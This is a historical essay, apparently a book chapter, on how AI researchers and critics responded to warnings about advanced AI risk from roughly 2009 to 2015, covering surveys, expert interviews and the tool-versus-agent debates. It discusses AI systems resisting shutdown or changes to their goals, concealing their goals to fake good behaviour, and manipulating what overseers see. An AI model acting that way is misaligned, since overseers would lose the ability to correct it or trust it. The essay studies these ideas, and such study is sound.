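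The panel worked in three subgroups. The first covered the pace of progress, public concerns and the control of intelligent systems. The second covered shorter-term problems, such as protecting privacy, getting programs to explain their reasoning, and handing tasks smoothly between people and machines. The third covered legal and ethical questions, including who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and what happens when a machine appears to care about people but feels nothing.

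The subgroup on pace and control is the one relevant to the warnings. Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup wanted to tell people outside the field that these outcomes were unlikely, share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and turn attention back to shorter-term challenges.

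But the panel had set out to examine concerns "expressed by lay people" and popularised by science fiction. Horvitz and Selman mention novels and films about robots out of control, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and Ray Kurzweil, whom they treat as the leading utopian. The members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the interim report does not name Omohundro, Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and it does not discuss Omohundro's argument about resources and shutdown, which he had presented a year before the Asilomar meeting. The panel is therefore good evidence that leading researchers thought the outcomes unlikely, but poor evidence that they had studied the best arguments for them and found a mistake.

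The interim report also does not set out the rationale it proposed to share, though its remarks on slow progress suggest part of it. A LessWrong reader later emailed David McAllester, who had chaired a subgroup, to ask whether anyone had made progress on sharing it. McAllester answered that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of "an AI chain reaction in the next few decades". He added that he was trying his hardest to bring one about. Horvitz said that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but when an interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no and admitted to mixed feelings.

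The subgroup was skeptical but still recommended research. Its members agreed that more work would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and find out how likely its different forms were. The subgroup on shorter-term problems recommended research on defences against malicious software that used AI, although it knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used such software. The panel evidently had no general objection to preparing for problems that had not happened yet, but it thought an intelligence explosion was very unlikely.

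### What 37 experts told Alexander Kruel

The panel reported only a shared view, so it is hard to tell how far individual researchers disagreed. From 2011, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who wrote as XiXiDu, emailed academics and other experts individually to ask what they thought of the risks, and published their answers. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his standard email. In it, Kruel said that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic position and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog". He also listed the people who had already taken part.

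Of the 37 interviewees in AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 20 gave dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming nothing disrupted progress. Their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070, respectively.

Most nevertheless seem to have found human extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, put its probability at "Zero" and called the idea ludicrous. He also gave rapid self-improvement no chance, because he thought a program that learns becomes better informed but not more intelligent. Tim Finin of the University of Maryland said 0.001, Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories less than 1%, and Peter Gacs about 1%. William Uther thought that machines were unlikely to run amok and that an off switch would usually deal with them if they did. Michael Dyer, by contrast, considered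 the loss of human dominance "a foregone conclusion" and gave it 100%. He expected humanity to avoid extinction only if its "robot masters" decided to keep some people around.

The predicted dates show at least two kinds of unworried researcher. Bentley and Cohen were calm because they thought general intelligence was so far off. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, and J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on giving machines a conscience, both gave it an even chance of arriving by 2030 but were not alarmed. Wang held that an AI system's experience would shape its behaviour as much as its design did, so people would have to educate it to be friendly. Hall thought that ordinary testing and quality control would be enough, and that the most likely route to extinction was a military doomsday machine with an AI inside it. Researchers of the first kind might change their minds if progress sped up, but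 this would not trouble Wang or Hall because they already expected it.

Kruel's question about extinction was also easy to misread. He asked for the probability of extinction "as a result of badly done AI", and defined badly done AI as AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved to be harmless. Strictly, this is the probability of extinction if somebody builds such a system. If a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will build one, and a 50% chance that it would be fatal, the correct answer to Kruel is 50%, but the researcher's overall estimate of the danger is 0.5%. Cohen's reply, "From where I sit today, near zero", may well have been his overall estimate. A later version of the question added a limit of 100 years, so the researchers did not all answer the same question.

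In Kruel's *QA with experts on risks from AI 2*, Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of the field, gave a 90% chance that AI would do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people by 2100, and a 90% chance that such a system would then raise itself to superhuman ability within five years. Together, these make superhuman AI this century about 80% likely. Yet he put the probability of extinction from AI this century at 0.01%. If that was his overall estimate, he thought superhuman AI would cause extinction in only about one case in 8,000. LessWrong commenters found this odd. One suggested, as an explanation, that machines built to do jobs would have no goals beyond those jobs, so a stationer's software would fill orders for paperclips without trying to make as many as possible. Nilsson may have thought this, but it assumes that the builders have got the objective right.

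The sample has other limits. Nobody knows how many people ignored the emails, though Marvin Minsky, the first person Kruel wrote to, never replied. The interviewees included people from outside AI, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Of the 27 who gave sufficiently detailed predictions, AI Impacts classed 10 as AGI researchers, far more than their share of the field. It also describes the answers on extinction it quotes as an arbitrary selection.

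Some LessWrong readers disliked the questions too. One feared that the questions would make researchers less receptive to serious discussion of the risk, and another complained that most interviewees did not seem to know Omohundro's argument. Somebody edited LessWrong's page about the project, *Interview series on risks from AI*, to call the project "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Kruel replied on the discussion page that he had twice asked the community for improvements and had changed the questions both times. The interviews are a useful record of the reasons people gave for their views, but they are nearly useless as a measure of how common each view was.

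### The Müller and Bostrom survey

A more careful attempt was the survey that Müller and Bostrom ran from Oxford in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. To avoid loaded terms such as "singularity", they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

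| | Philosophy and theory of AI conference | AGI conferences | Greek AI association | 100 most-cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 43 of 88 (49%) | 72 of 111 (65%) | 26 of 250 (10%) | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| Median year for a 50% chance | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Average probability that the outcome is "on balance bad" | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Average probability that it is "extremely bad" | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |

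The survey defined "extremely bad" as an existential catastrophe. People who had attended the AGI conferences gave this outcome the highest probability, and they supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so the overall average of 18% is a poor guide to opinion in mainstream AI research. The figures for the most-cited authors are more useful. They thought a good outcome much more likely than a bad one, giving an average of 60% to the two favourable answers together and 21% to the two unfavourable ones. But unlike Hayes, they did not put the chance of catastrophe close to zero.

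An average of only 29 answers can mislead. If two of the most-cited authors had given a 100% chance of catastrophe and the other 27 had given 1%, the average would still have been about 8%. The figure could reflect widespread mild concern, or a few very worried people in a field where nearly everyone else was unworried.

Who chose to answer matters even more. The invitation named the forthcoming book in which Bostrom would use the results, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI's ambitions for decades, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and said that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents by personal email to find out whether they felt the same, and got three more answers. Two came from the group of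 most-cited authors, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's average. Three answers are too few to settle the question, and the 25 who still did not answer may have shared Dreyfus's opinion.

Other answers fit the view that nobody knew how to build general intelligence. Asked which research approaches might contribute most, respondents chose cognitive science most often (48%), ahead of neural networks (40%), and about a third selected "currently completely unknown" methods. The most-cited authors gave a median chance of only 5% that machines would go from human level to far beyond it within two years, but 50% that they would do so within thirty. So even among people willing to answer the question, only a minority expected Yudkowsky's rapid intelligence explosion.

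An earlier poll had shown much more doubt about human-level AI. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that gave AI its name, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, so the difference between the polls does not show that opinion shifted by several decades in seven years. However, the 2006 respondents were already at the conference and had not selected themselves by answering an email about superintelligence.

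### Dissent inside the field

AI researchers had never been unanimous about the risks. In 1973, the AI pioneer Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". Stuart Russell recalls in Edge's *Defining Intelligence* that the question of control was already being considered in 1994, along with the prospect of mass unemployment. On his website, in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he complained that AI researchers had worked for over fifty years on the single assumption that "the more intelligent, the better".

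One dissenter in Kruel's series was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who answered in 2011. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second.

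Legg's answers show that someone could build AI for a living and still take the warnings seriously. They are weaker evidence that the mainstream was divided, because he had ties to the outsiders. His doctoral thesis was on superintelligent machines, and he had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for his work. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how events would go. He thought it more likely that the people who understood the first human-level system would scale it up to something significantly superhuman before it started to improve itself. He did not know how fast this self-improvement would be, and accepted that it might be impossible.

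David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, told Kruel that he had long had questions about the risks of AI and was surprised that more people did not. But he was not worried "right now" because the technical problems seemed so difficult.

### Did distant dates justify waiting?

Plaisted's "right now" implies that people could deal with the danger when it came closer, and most of those who weren't worried assumed the same. Whether they could depends on how long the work would take as well as on when the machines would arrive.

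Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes twenty years of research. Work begun in 2013 would finish in 2033, and work begun in 2030 would finish in 2050. The most-cited authors in the Müller and Bostrom survey gave median dates of 2024 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence and 2050 for a 50% chance. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, the chance that such machines arrive before the research is finished is 24% with the 2013 start and 50% with the 2030 start. Waiting adds 26 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared, even though in 2013 the 50% date was almost forty years away.

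If Brooks's timetable of several centuries was right, delaying the research would do almost no harm. If Halevy was right that friendliness is relatively easy, the research might take two years instead of twenty, and it could safely wait until somebody had a working design. Both positions were consistent, but they required confidence about the date or the difficulty of the problem, and a median estimate of 2050 was not enough by itself to justify waiting.

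The better argument for waiting is that early research may be wasted. Legg described a "chicken and egg issue", in which nobody can make a system safe without knowing what it is or how it will work. He thought researchers could usefully study some theoretical questions in advance, but that abstract analysis would otherwise be "very shaky". Wang asked whether anyone would have told the Wright brothers to make the aeroplane provably safe before building one.

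This objection reduces the value of an early start, but eliminates it only if none of the early work carries over. Suppose that half of the twenty years' work has to wait until 2030, when the design becomes clear. Researchers who do the other half beforehand finish in 2040, when the chance that the machines have already arrived is 35%. Those who do nothing until 2030 still finish in 2050, when the chance is 50%. The early start then lowers the risk by 15 percentage points instead of 26. A commenter in *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, also expected AGI to be far off and agreed that much of the work, but "not all", would have to wait until it was clearer which approaches were promising. Another commenter there thought that safety research was probably mostly premature.

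Wang's comparison depends on people being able to learn from failures. When an early aeroplane crashed, it killed the people in it, and other engineers learned from the wreck. The outsiders warned that the first serious failure of a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to correct the next one. If progress beyond human level were slow, as the most-cited authors expected, people would probably see smaller failures first and Wang's comparison would be a good one. But those authors still gave fast progress a 5% chance, which is hardly negligible if the result could be extinction.

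Some researchers were also more concerned about other problems. Nilsson thought nuclear terrorism a greater risk this century than AI, Plaisted worried more about nuclear and biological weapons, and Cohen had "more pressing matters to worry about", including water and war. These are sensible reasons for most people to work on something else, but they don't show that nobody should work on AI risk, and several of the unworried researchers thought some people should. Uther called it a worthwhile goal for a small number of researchers, though not an urgent one. Despite his 0.01% estimate, Nilsson wanted work to start immediately with slightly more funding than it had, and to grow as AGI came nearer. Others, including Finin and Rohrer, saw no need for more funding.

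Müller and Bostrom knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity, so they concluded that people had better investigate. This is a reasonable case for some research, but it doesn't show how much is needed, and one could make the same argument about many other technologies. Legg wanted "much more" money for the problem, but doubted that money alone would achieve a great deal. He also thought that if people waited until the whole field was worried, companies and governments might by then be starting to panic in secret, which could lead to an arms race.

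## Critics who took the arguments seriously and rejected parts of them

Most of the researchers who answered Kruel wrote only a few lines about the warnings. Four people argued with the Singularity Institute at much greater length between 2008 and 2012, but none represented mainstream AI research. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang belonged to the small AGI community, Holden Karnofsky evaluated charities, and Robin Hanson was an economist.

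### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was close to the people he criticised. He had founded the AGI conference series, and in 2008 his company, Novamente, and the institute jointly funded the start of OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. He was the institute's director of research for a time, at least in title, and was still an adviser in 2010. Then commenters on his blog began telling him that building an AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everybody, and one compared doing so to the Holocaust. Goertzel replied in October 2010 with an essay that appears on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

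He used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, as he thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could. His quarrel was with "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself:

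1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself too fast for people to stop it.
4. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

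Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises. He found the first plausible but was not convinced of it, and he agreed much less with the other three. Human values had taken many forms over history, which suggested to him that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress to that point. He thought the probability of the fourth premise would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

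If the last three premises each have a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is 73%, which fits "highly likely". If Goertzel's doubts lower each to 50%, that chance falls to 12.5%. His objections would therefore defeat the Scary Idea but still leave a risk large enough to justify a good deal of safety research.

His weakest point is about human values. People in 1800 and people today disagree about slavery, but both want food, friendship and some variety in their lives. Their disagreement does not show that a powerful system could safely leave one of these out.

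Goertzel also doubted that anybody could supply the proof. A proof is about a mathematical object, but a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists keep revising. The proof would also need an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. His own closest attempt at a provably safe design, GOLEM, needed far too much computing power for anyone to build it.

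He proposed instead to build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and to study their ethics along with their intelligence. Once people had a tested theory, they could decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. He thought delay had a downside too, because advanced AGI might cure diseases that were killing people. The plan is sensible if early systems improve slowly. But if the third premise is true and the threshold is low, one of these early systems might be the one that takes off.

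### Goertzel's dialogue with Muehlhauser

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, conducted between January and March 2012, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) tried to find out where they disagreed. Both thought that AGI was likely this century and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. But Goertzel felt that some goals were simply stupid. His example was a machine that reshapes every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, a goal he called "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied, in the spirit of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that by the definition of intelligence both men used, the goal was stupid only by human standards, which the machine would not share.

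Goertzel then made a better argument, that pursuing an explicit goal takes so much computation that a real system may depend partly on processes no explicit goal controls. Such a system could drift from some goals towards others as it dealt with the world, and he thought it very unlikely to end up with a universe of Mickey Mouses as its goal. Muehlhauser relied on Omohundro's argument that a machine would resist changes to its goal. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for drift, but pointed out that the institute, which paid people to write, had produced no rigorous argument that his Mickey Mouse machine was possible.

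Neither Omohundro nor Goertzel had proved his case. Omohundro gave a reason why a system would try to keep its goal, but this does not show that a system made of many loosely controlled processes would succeed. But Armstrong's question about drift applies to Goertzel, who had no real explanation of why goals would drift towards anything people would like.

Goertzel's direct objection to Omohundro was less successful. He thought the drives would appear only if many separate AIs competed for resources. But Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it were the only AI in the world.

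Goertzel's objection about random minds was stronger. In 2010 Salamon gave a guest lecture to a class that he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its builders had based it on an explicit theory of friendliness, since a mind drawn at random would not be friendly. Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a system a friendly-looking goal and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care among people. According to him, she then retreated to saying that the risk was at least not zero, so people should be very careful.

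Goertzel was right about this. Most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses, but bricklayers build houses. The outsiders needed to show that AI builders, unlike bricklayers, did not know how to get the result they wanted. Their arguments about leaving things out of an objective supported that claim much better than the argument from a random draw.

Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser did not repudiate it. He said it was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier, and he promised to write up his conclusions once he had formalised the arguments. In their own chapter, he and Salamon claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence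 explosion "could destroy everything we value", which Goertzel found almost obvious.

One reader thought the missing argument was simple and supplied it in a few lines: a hard takeoff would make an AI immensely powerful, its goals would become permanent, and the results would be horrible unless those goals included everything people value. The argument is clear, but it rests on the premises that Goertzel had disputed.

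Goertzel hurt his standing with LessWrong readers by saying in the same dialogue that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception were real. That is a reason to put less trust in his intuitions about what minds will do, but it has no bearing on whether the institute had published its argument, and Muehlhauser agreed with him about that.

### Karnofsky and tool AI

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose followers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In May 2012 he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, commented on a draft.

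Karnofsky's first objection was more pessimistic than anything the institute had written about its own plans. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built an extremely powerful AGI with a utility function it believed to be friendly, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, and that this one would be the world's largest bet on an untested theory.

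His alternative was tool AI, such as Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps is not designed to get people to drive its route, so tricking them would serve no purpose.

An agent and a tool can both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity. The agent then takes that action, while the tool shows a person the action, its probable results, and other actions that score well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and probably in an AGI. He thought a tool AGI might even help researchers design a safe agent, which would make all earlier work on friendliness unnecessary.

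If the factory controller were a tool, it would still calculate that using all 100 units of water gives the most output. But it would display "factory 100, town 0", and the managers would ask for another plan. Its objective would be just as bad, but the town would keep its water because a person had to read the plan first. This works as long as the forecast includes the town and the managers can understand it.

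Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that those conditions hid most of the difficulty. In a telephone conversation with Tallinn, Karnofsky had described a tool AGI as a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and reports the best action (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route. A general planner would have to find good plans among far too many to examine, which might require original research. Computer scientists took about thirty years to write a program that can solve any Rubik's cube in at most twenty moves, and a tool that outdid them would have to invent and write such programs itself.

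Explaining the answer would be just as hard. If somebody asks Deep Blue why a pawn should move, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The builders could require plans that people understand, but the program might then have to predict how people would react to its output. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program displays a reliable prediction that the patient will soon die, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

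This is a real danger, though it depends on how the program chooses what to display. Suppose the factory's plan has a thousand consequences and the screen has room for ten. A fixed rule that lists the ten largest changes in anyone's water supply will include the town, but a program that picks the ten items most likely to win the managers' approval will leave it out. Karnofsky wanted the first kind of display. Yudkowsky doubted that any program could explain a superhuman plan without working out which statements people would understand, which would bring it closer to the second kind.

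In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise by applying it to AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser. A practical approximation of AIXI would print its best policy and answer questions about the policy's effects by a fixed procedure. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy. Karnofsky argued that this was better than developing a theory of friendliness first, because it allowed experiments.

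Yudkowsky answered that nobody would be able to read AIXI's predictions. AIXI combines a huge number of programs that predict its sensory input, and one might represent the world as atoms while another uses something no person would recognise. AIXI's equation can also score only that input, so people could ask it for a plan that gave good readings on the town's water meter, but not for one that gave the town water. This is a good objection to AIXI but a weaker one to tools in general, since people can read the map in Google Maps.

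The two sides also disagreed about what people would build. Yudkowsky noted that much software acts without human approval. For example, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Muehlhauser added in July that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had already considered reckless builders, and doubted that they would slow down to use the institute's theory either. He thought security measures to stop them would do more good.

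Yudkowsky responded to the 90% figure by asking what Karnofsky knew that a hundred experts would miss, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He also rejected the idea, which he associated with Goertzel, that his work relied on mathematical proof for safety. He wanted to prove that an AI's goals would stay the same when it rewrote itself, but he didn't think this would make the AI safe, because most goals that look good at first glance would kill people even if they never changed. He thought the hard part was choosing the right thing to prove. Neither man had much evidence for a number, but Karnofsky was plainly more worried than the institute about what would happen if it succeeded in building its AGI.

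Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work mattered only if AGI came in a sudden jump. Otherwise, specialised programs would change the world first and make the theory obsolete. In the conversation with Tallinn, he had compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Muehlhauser replied that the institute was not committed to one design and wanted experts who could judge any design, including tools. That answers the charge of betting on a single scenario, but Karnofsky observed that a broader mission needed stronger evidence that the institute would be good at it.

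### Doubts about the institute

Karnofsky thought such evidence was scarce. The institute had few impressive endorsements and few achievements that an outsider could measure. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they lacked the successes he would have expected from such people. It spent most of its time on things other than AI theory, and in 2009 it had lost $118,000 to theft. He advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money aside for a better organisation.

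Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in the institute's writing. In his July reply he agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that he and its other staff had often overestimated their own rationality. The institute had won judgments against two former employees for the full $118,000 but had recovered only several thousand dollars.

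He rejected the advice to donors. He thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting another, and said the institute had put off direct research because a proper team would cost at least a few million dollars a year. Donors could reasonably have accepted all his concessions and still disagreed about whether to fund the reforms.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project and had become an advocate of work on AI risk. Karnofsky (2016) summarised the reasons in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and gave a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic so important must have experts, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments. His best guess at those counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents.

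He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, and its reception surprised him. He found the criticisms he saw unconvincing, and none of them used his argument about tools. Reports from an early 2015 conference in Puerto Rico confirmed his new view that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

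He also had a technical reason. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and both reinforcement learning and deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect. He had recognized both possibilities in 2012 but thought each unlikely.

Only the technical reason bears on tool AI itself. The fact that AI researchers did not use Karnofsky's argument shows that he was wrong about why they were silent, but it does not refute the argument, since they may never have thought about it. The technical reason concerns what is easy to build, and Karnofsky had not withdrawn his claim that a tool would be safer than an agent if anyone could build one. He still saw some potential in tools. He did not think he had been careless in 2012, and he said that people who still held his old views were not necessarily unreasonable.

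### Wang on learned motives

Muehlhauser also corresponded with Wang, who worked at Temple University. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) began in April with much the same list of agreed statements, though Wang's agreement depended on what "AGI" meant. Muehlhauser suggested that anyone who accepted the statements should want faster research on safety and slower research on capabilities, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe.

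Wang's objection followed from the view he also gave Kruel. If experience helps shape a learning system's motives, nobody can settle its safety in advance. Suppose two factories install identical controllers that learn what to aim for. Managers at the first factory reward their controller for leaving water for the town, while managers at the second reward only output. After a year, the first controller protects the town's water supply and the second drains it. Nobody could have told which would be safe by reading the code on the first day, because both controllers had the same code.

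That is a strong objection to any plan that relies on a proof about the original program. But an inspector could still have asked which kinds of training would make the controllers dangerous, and that question can also be studied in advance. If Omohundro was right that capable systems protect their goals, education would have to give a controller good goals before it learned to protect them, which might happen as early as its third year. Its teachers would also judge its progress largely by its behaviour, and a controller that concealed its goals could fake good behaviour.

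A LessWrong commenter thought that Wang's remarks on changing goals resembled recent posts there about learning utility functions. Wang's kind of system does partly resemble Dewey's value learner, but Dewey's agent is looking for the right objective, whereas the motives of a system like Wang's change, with no guarantee that they improve.

### Hanson on how progress spreads

The oldest of the four disputes was about economics. In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began to argue on *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson opened by asking whether to fund an imaginary company called UberTool. Companies use tools to improve other tools, which can in turn improve the first ones, much as a self-improving AI is supposed to improve itself. Hanson expected AI progress to be spread over many firms and systems that learned from one another, while Yudkowsky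 thought a single system able to rewrite its own software could pull far ahead.

Suppose one project doubles its capability every month, while everyone else doubles theirs once a year. If they start level and the project keeps its discoveries secret, after a year it is 2,048 times as capable as its rivals. If rivals can buy or copy each improvement three months later, it is never more than eight times as capable. But if its capability doubles every week, the same three-month delay lets it become about 8,000 times as capable. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on improvements spreading quickly relative to how fast the leader makes them, and nobody in 2008 could measure either rate because the machines did not exist.

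Even sympathetic readers found Yudkowsky's side of the debate hard to follow. Muehlhauser quoted one, Chris Hallquist, who had tried to write about it and complained that Yudkowsky's points were "not clearly articulated at all". In his reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser argued that there was reason to worry even without a sudden takeoff, because machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people liked. They might also multiply very fast without improving. If enough computers already existed when somebody wrote the first successful program, the world could go from one autonomous AI to ten billion as quickly as people could copy the software.

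In Hanson's picture, the first failures would be smaller, and other firms and governments would still be strong enough to respond to them. A bad objective would still be dangerous, since a thousand firms could each install a controller that ignored the town.

### Where they really disagreed

Karnofsky thought that building AI as a tool rather than an agent would avoid the worst of the hard problems. Yudkowsky did not insist that capable AI must be an agent, but he denied that a tool would avoid those problems. Goertzel and Wang expected experience to keep shaping an AI's goals, whereas Muehlhauser, following Omohundro, expected a capable system to resist changes to its goals.

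Critics also disputed how fast capability would rise. Hanson and Karnofsky doubted there would be a sudden jump, and Goertzel thought one unlikely before AGI had clearly reached human level. The last dispute was over whether anyone could usefully develop a theory of safety before there were systems to test it on. Goertzel and Karnofsky wanted to experiment first, and Wang's view of learning supported the same approach. Yudkowsky thought failure was certain without some theory in advance.

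Whether theory must come before experiments depends largely on how fast AI advances, as it did with Wang's comparison to the Wright brothers. Experiments can safely come first only if people can still fix the next system after one fails badly.

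## How the field's response changed between 2014 and 2017

Until 2013, the outsiders' most persistent critics argued with them on blogs and by email, while mainstream researchers mostly stayed out of the debate. In 2014, the warnings reached the newspapers. By the summer of 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had turned some of them into machine-learning problems that a graduate student could work on.

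### The publicity of 2014

Part of the change came before the publicity. Early in 2014 Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel, proposed a hundred-year programme of studies on AI and society to Stanford University, which accepted in June. Horvitz (2014) lists eighteen topics for the programme in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, including privacy, warfare and the loss of control of AI systems. He asks whether loss of control is possible, how it might happen, and what research would help people to prevent it or rule it out. He was hardly alarmed. He expected delays in putting useful AI to work, which he said were already causing deaths, to keep outweighing the concerns, and he thought that people's anxieties needed an answer even if they were unwarranted. But he now treated loss of control as an open question, whereas in 2009 part of his panel had wanted to explain to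 the public why scientists felt comfortable.

On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* printed an article by Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks, and complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on them outside a few small institutes, including FHI and MIRI.

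Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like summoning a demon. Russell's comment about omitted variables appeared on the website Edge in November, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

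Musk and Hawking drew far more attention to the subject than the outsiders had, but their fame was not evidence that they were right. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, who had voiced similar fears, were not AI researchers. Russell was an AI researcher. His argument made much the same point as Yudkowsky's and was no more rigorous, but he had co-written the field's textbook, and he used terms any engineer would recognise, such as variables and functions.

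### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded in 2014, invited both camps to a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers excluded journalists so that people could speak freely. The programme, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), shows a very different group of participants from the AAAI panel, which had included none of the nine main outsiders. Both of that panel's chairs helped to organise the new meeting, as did Russell, the founders of DeepMind and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Bostrom, Armstrong and Dewey appear with them in the group photograph. Much of the programme was more conventional, with sessions on law, jobs, and how and when anybody might create human-level AI.

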